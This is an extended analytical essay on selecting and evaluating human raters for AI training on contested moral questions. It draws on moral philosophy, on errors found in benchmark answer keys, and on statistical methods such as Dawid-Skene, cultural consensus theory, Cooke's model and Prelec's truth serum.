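Reviewers had little chance to catch these errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-minute limit on checking, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that reviewers did not have to verify answers fully.

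The organizers probably raised the share of wrong official answers by keeping only questions that leading AI models got wrong. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, ten of which have a wrong official answer. The models correctly answer 80 percent of the 90 sound questions, so 18 of those stay in. The models also appear to fail all ten faulty questions, since a correct response doesn't match the official answer. Ten of the 28 remaining questions are then faulty, or 36 percent, compared with 10 percent of those submitted. A developer who builds a rater test from questions that most candidates fail will run into the same problem.

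In a later revision of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the official answers overall and 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent rose to 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. FutureHouse had compared answers with published research, so its 30 percent doesn't directly measure expert disagreement, but part of the gap clearly comes from how many experts had to object.

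In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only clarified the wording, and the uncertain group included questions that needed a specialist the team didn't have and others on which experts continued to disagree, so these figures don't show that three quarters of the answers were wrong. After the corrections, AI models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was faulty. This gain is weaker evidence for the corrections than it seems, because the researchers had used AI models to help find the faults and propose repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

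Unlike the dispute over disclaimers, many of these disagreements ended when someone read the relevant research or corrected the question. The original reviewers may well have found the same errors with an afternoon instead of five minutes.

### What a credential certifies

A degree or licence certifies that its holder has learned a body of knowledge, and the GPQA results suggest that this knowledge is hard to replace. A developer that could hire pharmacists would be foolish to have laypeople check drug interactions. But pharmacists also have to look up the particular interaction, and if the developer pays by the item and expects an answer in two minutes, it will mostly get answers from memory.

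Credentials are also weak evidence that a rater will be consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies on two occasions. Pathologists who first diagnosed atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated that diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. A developer should therefore show even highly qualified raters some items twice, using outputs from the system it is training. The psychiatrists disagreed much more about boundaries in GPT-5's responses than in the other models', so raters who agree on one model's outputs may not agree on another's.

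A medical licence doesn't give its holder the right to decide how a company's chatbot should treat people. A psychiatrist may know better than the developer whether repeated disclaimers drive suicidal users away, and researchers could test that. Suppose they found that disclaimers made some users leave but stopped others from mistaking the chatbot for a doctor. Two raters could accept that finding and still weigh the two effects differently. Unless some people are experts in morality as well as medicine, the developer can't settle that disagreement by finding a more qualified psychiatrist.

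## What can be required of raters without presupposing the disputed answer?

A developer can't look up who is right about a contested moral question, but it still doesn't want raters who skim the text or take money from one side. It needs requirements that exclude them without excluding people for holding a particular view. Philosophers have worked on versions of this problem by asking who is fit to judge moral questions, works of art or political decisions.

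### Rawls's competent judges

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, looked for a reasonable method of settling conflicts between people's interests. He began by describing a class of "competent moral judges", who have four traits to a sufficient degree:

- Intelligence, though no more than normal, since Rawls assumed that ordinary people have moral insight as well as brilliant ones.
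- Knowledge of what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and of the particular facts of the case.
- Reasonableness. The judge follows evidence, looks for reasons for and against each option, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for their own biases.
- Sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. The judge has experienced the goods at stake or can imagine what they mean to the people who value them, and considers each interest as carefully as their own.

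Rawls deliberately left the judge's conclusions off this list because he wanted to use agreement among competent judges as evidence for moral principles. If he had defined competent judges as people who accept those principles, they would have agreed by definition, and their agreement would not have supported the principles. A developer makes this mistake if it admits only raters who agree with its policy on eating meat and then cites their agreement to defend the policy.

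Competent people can still judge badly, so Rawls added seven conditions for a "considered" judgment:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
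5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
7. The judge does not reach the decision by consciously applying ethical principles.

Paid rating often breaks several of these conditions. Raters who think they will lose work for giving unexpected answers have a reason not to give them. Many test items are invented, two minutes is too short for a careful inquiry, and anyone following written guidelines is consciously applying principles. Rawls needed the condition against applying principles because he wanted to test principles, so most developers can ignore it. But a developer could easily promise that verdicts on contested items will never count against a rater, and pay for enough time to read both sides.

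The sixth condition prevents a developer from using Rawls's method to write an answer key. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third don't know, Rawls counts none of their judgments as considered. Contested questions are roughly the ones on which this happens. O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* defends Rawls against a charge of relativism partly by noting that he uses only judgments on which competent judges agree. Rawls hoped that principles drawn from those cases, rather than a count of competent judges, would eventually resolve some disputed ones, such as how to justify punishment.

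### Hume and the key in the barrel

Hume had attempted something similar for art in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). Searle's (2017) synopsis of the essay lists five qualities that Hume expected of a good critic: strong sense, delicacy of imagination, practice, comparison and absence of prejudice. Like Rawls's traits, these leave open what the critic will conclude. But Hume treated the joint verdict of good critics as the standard of taste itself, whereas Rawls treated competent judges' agreement as evidence for principles that still had to pass other tests.

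Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and like it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. The people who laughed can then see that the two men have good palates, even though their own are worse.

Hume also accepted that two good critics would sometimes disagree without either being wrong, because they differed in temperament or in the customs of their time and country. A reader might love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. Many of raters' disagreements about length and layout are probably of this kind, and in those cases a developer has no reason to look for the better judge.

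### Can anyone identify a moral expert?

Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and have plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach sound moral conclusions more often than people who don't. Others have made the related claim that philosophical training makes moral intuitions more reliable, which Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, calls the expertise defence. A 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman casts doubt on that claim. They found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral puzzles affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. But the study barely tests Singer's argument, which rests mainly on information and time to reflect, because it measured responses to short puzzles.

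Sarah McGrath accepts that some people may be much better than others at moral questions, but she denies that anyone can currently tell who they are. People can recognise a good weather forecaster because they can see whether it rained. In ethics, she writes, there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" (quoted in Sherman 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*). McGrath adds that philosophers' careful study of moral issues has not led them to agree. She even doubts that study is the right training, since she finds it equally plausible that people learn to judge well by growing up among virtuous people who rarely examine arguments.

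Her argument fits how people treat moral advice. Most people will take a pharmacist's word about a drug but would find it odd to take someone's word that eating meat is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes this suspicion to people's reluctance to defer to someone who is no better placed to judge than they are.

If nobody can identify better judges, a developer might set no requirements, treat all raters as equals and follow the majority, but this is still a decision about whose judgment counts. Sherman shows that it has consequences many people would reject. In a 2014 Gallup poll, Americans were most divided over abortion and doctor-assisted suicide, so someone who gave every respondent's view equal weight would roughly suspend judgment on both. They would also have to become highly confident that human cloning is wrong, because a large majority thought so,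 even if they had tentatively believed the opposite, as Sherman had.

*McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (King, 2011) argued that the key premise of McGrath's case was poorly supported and probably false. In reply, McGrath conceded that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents' moral judgment, because many of those opponents had money in the slave trade. A person can therefore have grounds to doubt how somebody reached a moral view without first showing that the view is wrong.

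Sherman builds on this concession. He thinks one side in a moral dispute can claim to be better placed if three conditions hold: most people who have considered the matter agree that what it claims to have is an advantage, those who lack it would probably admit as much if they thought about it, and there is a plausible explanation of why they hadn't noticed.

These are sensible conditions for a rater requirement too, but Sherman's own use of them shows how they could favour one side. He supports same-sex marriage and equality between men and women, and he finds that his opponents are more likely to be dogmatic, attached to the status quo and unaware of common reasoning errors. Almost everyone dislikes dogmatism, but a test for attachment to the status quo would count against conservatives on nearly every question. Sherman replies that history shows no matching bias towards new moral ideas,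 which many conservatives would dispute. A developer whose staff mostly share one outlook could, in good faith, write a test that favours that outlook.

### Choosing between experts when no outcome will settle the matter

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials or ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

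Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. Few people today could predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check the prediction. Anyone can also check whether a mechanic's proposed repair fixes a car. But if somebody says that eating meat is wrong, no later event will let everyone see whether they were right.

Credentials also lose much of their value, since Goldman relies partly on track records to support them. People who have proved their expertise train and certify others, so we can reasonably infer that the others have learned something. Without the original proof, a degree in ethics mainly certifies knowledge of the debate. Goldman recognizes this as expertise in a weak sense, since somebody may know all the evidence and arguments in a field and still be wrong about its main questions. A developer could reasonably hire such a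 person to check whether a chatbot has described a moral position accurately.

Goldman is cautious about counting experts. Suppose a layperson thinks a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and an expert is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. After one endorsement, the layperson should be about 67 percent confident. A second endorsement from an equally reliable expert who worked independently raises this to 80 percent. But if the second expert merely copies the first, confidence should stay at 67 percent. In Goldman's notation, where H is the claim and X(H) and Y(H) mean that experts X and Y believe it, Y's agreement adds something only if:

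P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is true) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is false)

Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle behind this argument and says Goldman's formal case for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Settling that dispute would not help a layperson with a contested moral question, because nobody can establish how much more likely an expert is to endorse a moral claim when it is true than when it is false.

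Arguments and interests remain useful. A layperson who can't assess an expert's evidence can still notice that she answers every objection while her opponent doesn't answer hers. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of expertise and warns that a polished debater can imitate it. Outsiders can probably follow an argument about eating meat more easily than one about cancer drugs, since more of its premises are familiar.

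People can also suspect a conflict of interest without knowing the right answer. Goldman cites a finding that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove bias, since companies may have tested more promising drugs, but it is a good reason to ask who funded a study.

### Knowing better and being in charge

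Even an expert everyone could identify might have no right to decide for other people. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians summarizes the philosopher David Estlund's account of the case for rule by experts as three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know those answers better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two claims. He rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy, and asks of the person who knows better, "what makes you boss?" in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*.

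His own view is that nobody may hold power over others without a justification acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A Catholic bishop and a secular doctor might both be qualified, for example, and neither would accept the other as the authority on assisted dying. But somebody has to decide who is qualified. If that person requires everyone to accept that patients may choose how they die, the bishop is excluded from the start. Defining "qualified" by how people reason, following Rawls's example, would reduce the problem, but people also disagree about good reasoning, as McGrath's remark about moral training shows.

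Landa and Pevnick (2019) distinguish this worry about disagreement from Estlund's demographic objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on who the most knowledgeable citizens were. Educated people may know more about politics but also share biases that make their decisions worse. Citizens can reasonably worry about such biases without being able to name them. Ingham and Wiens generalize the objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* and argue that choosing voters by observed competence will often produce a biased group.

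A qualification test for raters could create a majority on a disputed question without asking anything about it. Suppose two equally large groups take a test of general knowledge, and 60 percent of the first group pass but only 30 percent of the second. On an unrelated moral question, 80 percent of the first group prefer answer A and 80 percent of the second prefer answer B, whether or not they passed. The two groups together are evenly split, but two thirds of the raters who pass come from the first group, so 60 percent of all those who pass prefer A.

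Jason Brennan accepts risks like these because he thinks letting incompetent people vote is a greater injustice. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that citizens are entitled to have any political power over them exercised competently, and by competent people. He compares voters to jurors. A jury that ignored the evidence would wrong the defendant even if its verdict happened to be correct. He therefore wants to limit voting to people with sufficient political competence, a moderate form of epistocracy.

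Brennan denies that this commits the expert/boss fallacy. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes part of his reply, where he says the fallacy is to treat expertise as sufficient reason for holding power. He claims instead that incompetence can be a reason to withhold power. The distinction is useful for choosing raters. A judge can dismiss a juror who slept through the trial without having an opinion about the defendant's guilt, and a developer can likewise dismiss a rater who didn't read the answers without taking a position on the disputed question.

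Critics of Brennan's proposal for voters argue that people reasonably disagree about what competence involves, so any test will face qualified objections. Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's requirement but considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote. Ingham and Wiens argue that a test would bias the electorate. Another objection is that excluding people expresses contempt for them. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) draws this objection from Thomas Christiano's view that breaking a democratic law one disagrees with shows contempt for fellow citizens' judgment.

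*Authority and Expertise* rejects rule by experts on other grounds. An expert's authority has to make up for other people's unreliability, and it can't do that if those people face much the same problems in following the expert. This is a serious obstacle for a developer that wants to leave moral questions to ethicists. If its staff can't tell whether eating meat is wrong, they will probably struggle to tell which ethicist to believe.

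Somebody who fails a rating test loses a job opportunity but keeps their rights as a citizen, so the complaint about contempt is weaker for raters than for voters. Estlund's requirement matters most when raters have authority to decide for the public. But the risk of a biased pool is just as serious when a developer uses raters only as evidence of what careful people think.

### Six requirements for raters

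Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives, and raters compare two answers. A requirement for raters favors one side if a careful and informed person could fail it because of their view on that question. A higher failure rate on one side isn't enough to show this, since those raters may have read less carefully. The table gives a fair and an unfair test for each of six requirements.

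| Requirement | A test both sides could accept | A test that favors one side |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the text | Say what each answer recommends | Pick the best summary from a list in which every option says "killing" |
| Knowing the relevant facts | Say who administers the drug under Oregon's law | Answer ten questions, all about abuses of such laws |
| Consistency | Give the same verdict when the two answers swap places | Give the same verdict on prescribing a lethal drug and switching off a ventilator |
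| Disclosed interests | Declare any pay from a campaign group or care provider | Declare any disability, and withdraw if you have one |
| Willingness to revise | Correct a factual claim after seeing the evidence | Change your verdict after reading an essay by one side |
| Stating the opposing case | Write a case that the other side recognizes as its own | Write a case that the developer's staff find convincing |

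The easiest requirement to defend is that raters understand the text, because nobody can compare answers they have misread. The main danger in testing this is loaded wording. Opponents often say "assisted suicide" and supporters often say "assisted dying", so a test writer should use both terms or quote the chatbot's answers directly.

Supporters and opponents of assisted dying should also agree that raters need the relevant facts, but they may disagree about which facts are relevant. Opponents may want raters to know how disabled patients can be pressured, and supporters may want them to know which kinds of pain cannot be relieved. A developer can let each side nominate facts and keep those that the evidence supports. It should not let either side veto a well-supported fact, because people could then block facts that contradict their false beliefs.

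Better still, the developer can supply the facts. Rawls expected judges to know the details of the case but only an average amount about the world. For example, a short briefing can explain that under Oregon's assisted-dying law, a doctor prescribes the drug and the patient takes it. Raters then only have to show that they understood the briefing, so the developer excludes fewer people for lacking prior knowledge.

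Consistency is a fair requirement only when both sides agree that two cases are alike. Everyone can accept that the order of the answers shouldn't matter. But many opponents of assisted dying see an important moral difference between giving a patient a lethal drug and stopping treatment, while many supporters don't. A developer that demands the same verdict on both has taken the supporters' side. Even a fair consistency test is easier to pass by applying a simple rule, such as "never", than by weighing every case. A consistent view can also be terrible. Sherman discusses David Killoren's point that defenders of slavery could hold their position without contradicting themselves.

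Both sides should accept that raters must disclose financial interests, since each would distrust a rater paid by the other. It is harder to set a rule for personal experience. Rawls didn't want judges to weigh their own interests, but he valued direct experience of the interests at stake, and a terminally ill rater may have both a personal interest and that experience. Excluding sick and disabled people would remove some of those who best understand what the answers mean for a patient. A developer should therefore ask about money and exclude people with a direct stake in the result, such as paid campaigners. It can invite raters to mention relevant experience, but it should not treat illness as a conflict of interest or require raters to reveal their health.

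Sherman argues that people should be willing to revise their beliefs because dogmatic people almost guarantee that their mistakes will survive. Most people accept this about their opponents, so they have some reason to accept it about themselves. But a developer shouldn't ask raters to treat every moral belief as negotiable, since somebody who would never reconsider whether slavery was wrong can still be an excellent rater. It also shouldn't reward raters for changing their verdicts, because that would select people who are easily persuaded. It can ask raters to correct a mistaken claim about Oregon's assisted dying law while leaving them free to keep the same verdict. Both an opponent who believes that taking life is always wrong and a supporter who believes that patients own their lives could pass.

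The ability to state the opposing case fairly comes closest to Rawls's idea of sympathetic knowledge. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a test of this ability, the ideological Turing test, in which people try to write as their opponents would and readers guess who is sincere. For even-handed grading, a developer would need supporters of assisted dying to grade the opponents' attempts and opponents to grade the supporters'. The developer would also have to supervise the test, since a chatbot can write either case in seconds.

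This is also the requirement that people are most likely to reject in good faith. Someone raised as McGrath describes, among virtuous people who seldom rehearse arguments, may judge individual cases well and still write a poor defense of the other side. Articulate people have an advantage whatever their view, and members of a minority may have heard the majority's arguments far more often than the majority has heard theirs. A developer has good reason to require this skill from raters who check whether a chatbot has described both positions fairly, but much less reason to require it from people who are asked only for their own opinion.

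## How can a rater's skill be measured without an answer key?

A developer that briefs raters on Oregon's assisted-dying law can check whether they understood the briefing, but it has no answer key for their judgments about which of two answers on assisted dying is better. Statisticians and anthropologists have worked on similar problems for decades, and their methods can sometimes estimate people's skill from their answers alone. These methods still need something to compare raters with, usually each other's answers, and on a contested question that comparison can make a minority opinion look like a lack of skill.

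### Dawid and Skene: grading the labels and the raters in turn

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had patient records in mind. Several people may record the same thing about a patient differently, and nobody knows which entry is right. The usual way to apply their method is to start with a guess, such as the majority's answer for each item, and then alternate between two steps. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the manual page for a crowdsourcing company's version, describes both:

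- Treat the current labels as true and work out each rater's error rates. These form a small table for each rater, because someone may rarely miss a harmful answer but often flag harmless ones.
- Use the error rates to estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.

Better labels improve the estimates of each rater's error rate, which in turn improve the labels, so the program repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. The final weights can favor an answer that most raters rejected. Suppose a rater who is right 90 percent of the time picks answer A, and two raters who are each right 60 percent of the time pick B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the first rater's vote puts the odds on A at 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. Each vote for B divides those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance that A is right.

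The method assumes that each item has one true label and that raters make their mistakes independently. These assumptions are reasonable for some of the rating work developers need. Coyne mentions a 2022 DeepMind project that asked raters whether an answer broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Most answers clearly do or don't offer such advice, so a rater who often disagrees with careful colleagues is probably making mistakes.

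Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs of answers, 60 about drug doses and 40 about moral questions such as eating meat. All ten are right on 90 percent of the dose pairs. On the moral pairs, seven always prefer the answer that takes a side and three always prefer the balanced one. The majority's choice becomes the "true" label on all 40 moral pairs. A simple version of the method, which gives each rater a single accuracy figure, would rate the seven at about 94 percent and the three at about 54 percent.

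A vote's weight is the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right. This weight is 2.75 for a member of the majority and 0.16 for a dissenter, so a dissenter's vote counts about a seventeenth as much, even on paracetamol, where dissenters are just as accurate. A developer could avoid this by running the method on the dose pairs alone.

If the batch contains only moral pairs, the program marks the three dissenters wrong every time. It then counts each of their votes as evidence for the answer they rejected. The more consistently the three dissent, the higher the probability it assigns to the answers of the other seven. With a five-five split, the data fit equally well whichever group is treated as accurate, so the program's starting guess determines the result.

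### Skill from match rates

Anthropologists often have to question people about a culture without knowing the right answers or who knows them best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed estimating both from how often people agree with each other, an approach called cultural consensus theory. They observed that tennis players would agree about tennis more than non-players would, because players know the answers and non-players have to guess.

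It has three main assumptions. There is one answer key for everyone, people answer independently, and each person knows the same share of answers throughout the questionnaire. Say that rater *i* knows any given answer with probability D_i and otherwise guesses between two options. Two raters who both know the answer always match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time. Their match rate is therefore D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j)/2, which rearranges to:

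2 × match rate − 1 = D_i × D_j

The left side is the match rate corrected for guessing. Suppose raters 1 and 2 match on 86 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 77 percent, and 2 and 3 on 74 percent. The corrected rates are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, so:

- D₁ × D₂ = 0.72
- D₁ × D₃ = 0.54
- D₂ × D₃ = 0.48

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.81, so Rater 1 knows 90 percent of the answers. Substituting D₁ = 0.9 into the first two equations gives D₂ = 0.8 and D₃ = 0.6. This method needs no answer key, but it needs at least three raters, because two give only one equation for two unknown skills. With ten raters there are 45 equations, and a program finds the skills that fit them best.

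The developer can then estimate the answer key by weighting each rater's answers by skill. In an example from Romney and colleagues, one informant has a skill of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If both call a statement true, there is a 93 percent chance that it is. If they disagree, there is an 86 percent chance that the more skilled informant is right.

To test the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Skills estimated without the answer key correlated 0.93 with skills calculated from it. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and to 37 when the researchers used only four students, two of whom were weak. It wrongly concluded that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most students thought so, when the star was Kirk Douglas. Romney and colleagues comment that nobody can guard completely against such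 errors. A developer can't detect them from the raters' answers alone, because agreement on a wrong answer produces the same pattern as agreement on a right one.

### Two camps and the three-to-one rule

The calculation produces skill estimates even when raters share no answer key, so researchers first check whether one key fits. They put the corrected match rates in a table with a row and a column for each rater. If everyone draws on the same key, each entry is the product of two raters' skills, so a single list of skills explains the whole table. The largest eigenvalue measures how much of the table the best-fitting list explains, and the second measures how much the best list for the remainder explains. By a common rule of thumb, the first should be at least three times the second. Each rater's entry in the best-fitting list, called a loading, should also be positive. On the students'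 test, the first eigenvalue was 13.95, the second was 2.71, and all the loadings were positive.

Suppose ten raters form two camps, one of seven and one of three. Members of a camp always agree with each other, while the two camps agree on half the questions and give opposite answers on the rest. The corrected match rate is 1 within a camp and 0 between camps, so the eigenvalues are 7 and 3. Their ratio is 2.3, so the rule correctly indicates that one answer key doesn't fit.

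If the split is eight to two, the eigenvalues are 8 and 2, and their ratio of 4 passes. The best list then gives the majority a skill of 1 and the two dissenters a skill of 0, the same score as someone who guessed every answer. A strict analyst would not proceed with those zeros, because loadings should be positive. But a developer that expects a few careless raters in every batch will probably think the two dissenters were careless.

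The developer can easily tell the difference by comparing the low scorers with each other. Two people who guessed will match about half the time, but these two match on every question. If there is only one dissenter, the developer would instead have to repeat some questions and see whether the answers stay the same.

The ratio is even less informative when camps disagree about everything. In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott (2008) applied the method to 19 United States Senate votes on labor issues from 2005 and 2006. One pattern explained nearly all the votes because the parties voted in opposite directions. The first eigenvalue was therefore 25 times the second, a ratio that could be mistaken for overwhelming consensus. Only the check on signs revealed the split, because more than half the senators had negative loadings.

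Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, suggest testing whether the estimated key and skills predict people's actual answers. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, but the developer should check the result for each rater. In the eight-two example, the key predicts 90 percent of all answers but does no better than chance on the two dissenters' answers.

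### When the consensus is false

A pool can also pass both checks when its answers are wrong. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after childbirth. They fitted the consensus model to answers from 135 people (98 lay women and 37 traditional birth attendants). The first eigenvalue was 5.5 times the second, every loading was positive, and average skill was 0.59.

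One shared belief, which 82 percent accepted, was that malevolent spirits cause life-threatening bleeding. The researchers had left the 14 professionally trained attendants, including doctors, nurses and midwives, out of the model, and none of them accepted this belief. Almost all of them said that a retained placenta can cause forceful bleeding, compared with about a third of the others.

Sibley and colleagues wanted to know what people believed so that health workers could address it, and their method worked well for that. If the same key were used to qualify raters, it would mark a midwife wrong on questions that could decide whether a woman lives. Her overall score might not even be low, since the trained attendants differed significantly from the lay women on only 20 of the 234 questions. An overall skill estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether a rater is right on the few questions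 where being right matters most.

In their theory, Romney and colleagues assumed that the questions concern a shared body of belief. They wrote that "preference" data, where each person may have an individual view, need other kinds of models.

### Models with several keys

Later researchers dropped the assumption of a single key. Mueller and Veinott's program sorts people into groups, estimates a key for each group, moves people to the group they fit best, and repeats. It does this for different numbers of groups and chooses the number that explains the answers well without adding too many keys. On the Senate votes, with no information about party membership, it found one group of 30 Democrats, two groups of 39 and 15 Republicans, and a fourth group of mostly moderate Democrats.

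They also reanalyzed data that Romney and colleagues had used, in which informants in Guatemala said which diseases are contagious and which need "hot" or "cold" remedies. One key fitted the answers on contagion, but Romney and colleagues had concluded that people shared no coherent beliefs about remedies. Mueller and Veinott found two camps, which agreed about roughly half the diseases but followed opposite rules for the rest: one mostly favored hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the others, while the other favored the reverse. Only 23 people answered the question about remedies, so the exact number of camps is uncertain.

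The method lets dissenting raters score highly on their own answer key. The three raters who always prefer balanced answers would count as skilled members of a minority. But people who share a false belief would get their own key just as easily. *When there is more than one answer key* (2008), another study of childbirth in Matlab, found separate keys for traditional and professionally trained attendants.

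Most preference datasets also have too few ratings for this kind of analysis, which needs many people to answer the same questions. Gürkan and Suchow (2023) address this in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* by describing each item with numbers taken from a neural network, so that answers about one item help predict answers about similar ones. They tested this on judgments such as how risky a technology is and how funny a joke is. Their model allows any number of answer keys and corrects for people who habitually use one end of a scale. But it assigns each person to only one group, so a rater who sides with one camp on eating meat and the other on assisted dying would fit neither well and might look unskilled.

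### Cooke's method: testing experts on something else

The mathematician Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out what he calls the classical model, which analysts use when they need experts to estimate something nobody can yet measure. The analysts mix in "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers they know and the experts don't, and give more weight to the experts who answer them better.

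For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range, with a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below the range and a 5 percent chance that it lies above. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find the truth below the range about once, above it about once, and about nine times between the middle estimate and each end of the range. Suppose an overconfident expert finds it five times in each of these four positions, so that half the true values fall outside the ranges. A perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests. Cooke uses this probability as the calibration score. He multiplies it by a score for how narrow the ranges are, because an expert who always gave enormous ranges could be calibrated but useless. He can also give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

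The method works only if skill on the seed questions carries over to other questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 using 33 professional studies. They calculated the weights from 80 percent of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20 percent. In 26 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts on a score that combines calibration and precision. It was less well calibrated than the simple average, so its advantage came from narrower ranges. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in a smaller set of earlier studies.

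This is fairly good evidence that skill on some factual questions carries over to others in the same field, but it doesn't establish that skill on seed questions carries over to the questions the experts were hired for, since those rarely have known answers. Skill is less likely to carry over between fields. Romney and colleagues expected one person's knowledge to vary greatly between subjects, such as sailing and tennis.

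Moral questions have no agreed answers to serve as seeds, but Cooke's method can still help with the factual parts of a contested question. A developer could use seed questions about accidents and the law to weight raters' estimates of how likely an eight-year-old is to be hurt during an hour alone. It should not use the same weights to decide whether that risk is acceptable, because they could favour one group's view, as the general-knowledge test did in the earlier example.

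### Rewarding the answer that is more common than people expect

The economist Drazen Prelec designed a method for questions that may have no checkable answer. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), he asks each person for an opinion and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The score for the opinion is:

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

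Suppose 40 percent of raters prefer answer A on assisted dying, but raters predicted, on average, that only 30 percent would. Everyone who chose A scores ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. Answer B got 60 percent against a predicted 70 percent, so everyone who chose B scores about -0.15. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Raters benefit from answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. Someone who favors A tends to expect more support for A than the average person predicts, and so expects A to be the underestimated answer. Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people start from the same general picture of the population, though real raters meet these conditions only roughly.

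Prelec's scheme is useful on contested questions because it gives raters a reason to report their own opinion even when they suspect that the developer wants a certain verdict. It also doesn't penalize people for holding a minority view. But the score doesn't measure how well anyone has thought about assisted dying. Two raters who choose A get the same 0.29 for their opinion, even if one spent an hour on the question and the other clicked at random. The scores might be a good basis for bonuses, but dismissing raters with low scores would remove honest people whose view turned out to be less common than expected.

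Raters' predictions of how others will answer are a more promising test of skill, because they can be checked against what the other raters said. If a developer hires people to judge what a community would find offensive, their job is to predict that community's answers, and the developer can score those predictions without deciding what is really offensive.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea to find true answers in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. One of their examples asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. To use invented figures, suppose 65 percent say yes but people predict on average that 75 percent will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, with 35 percent against a predicted 25 percent, and it is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg.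 The rule works here because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while those who get it wrong expect little disagreement. In the paper's factual tests, the rule made about 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting.

On a moral question, the rule selects whichever opinion is more common than people predict. Suppose 20 percent of raters think eating meat is wrong and correctly predict that 20 percent will say so. The other 80 percent seldom meet a vegetarian and predict 5 percent. The average prediction is 8 percent, so "wrong" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. Vegetarians may well have thought harder about the question than most people, but the rule could also select a conspiracy theory, because members of any small group tend to know that they are outnumbered, while outsiders forget that the group exists. A surprisingly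 popular answer is a sign of knowledge only if the minority predicts the majority's views better because it knows more.

### Using these methods on data about preferences and values

A consensus score can easily mislead when it is applied to opinions. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory to compare ten language models with people in ten countries who had answered the World Values Survey. On some topics the models got higher "competence" scores than the people did. Pothugunta and Lalor rightly warn that these scores measure closeness to the majority's answers and should not be taken as a sign of better cultural knowledge.

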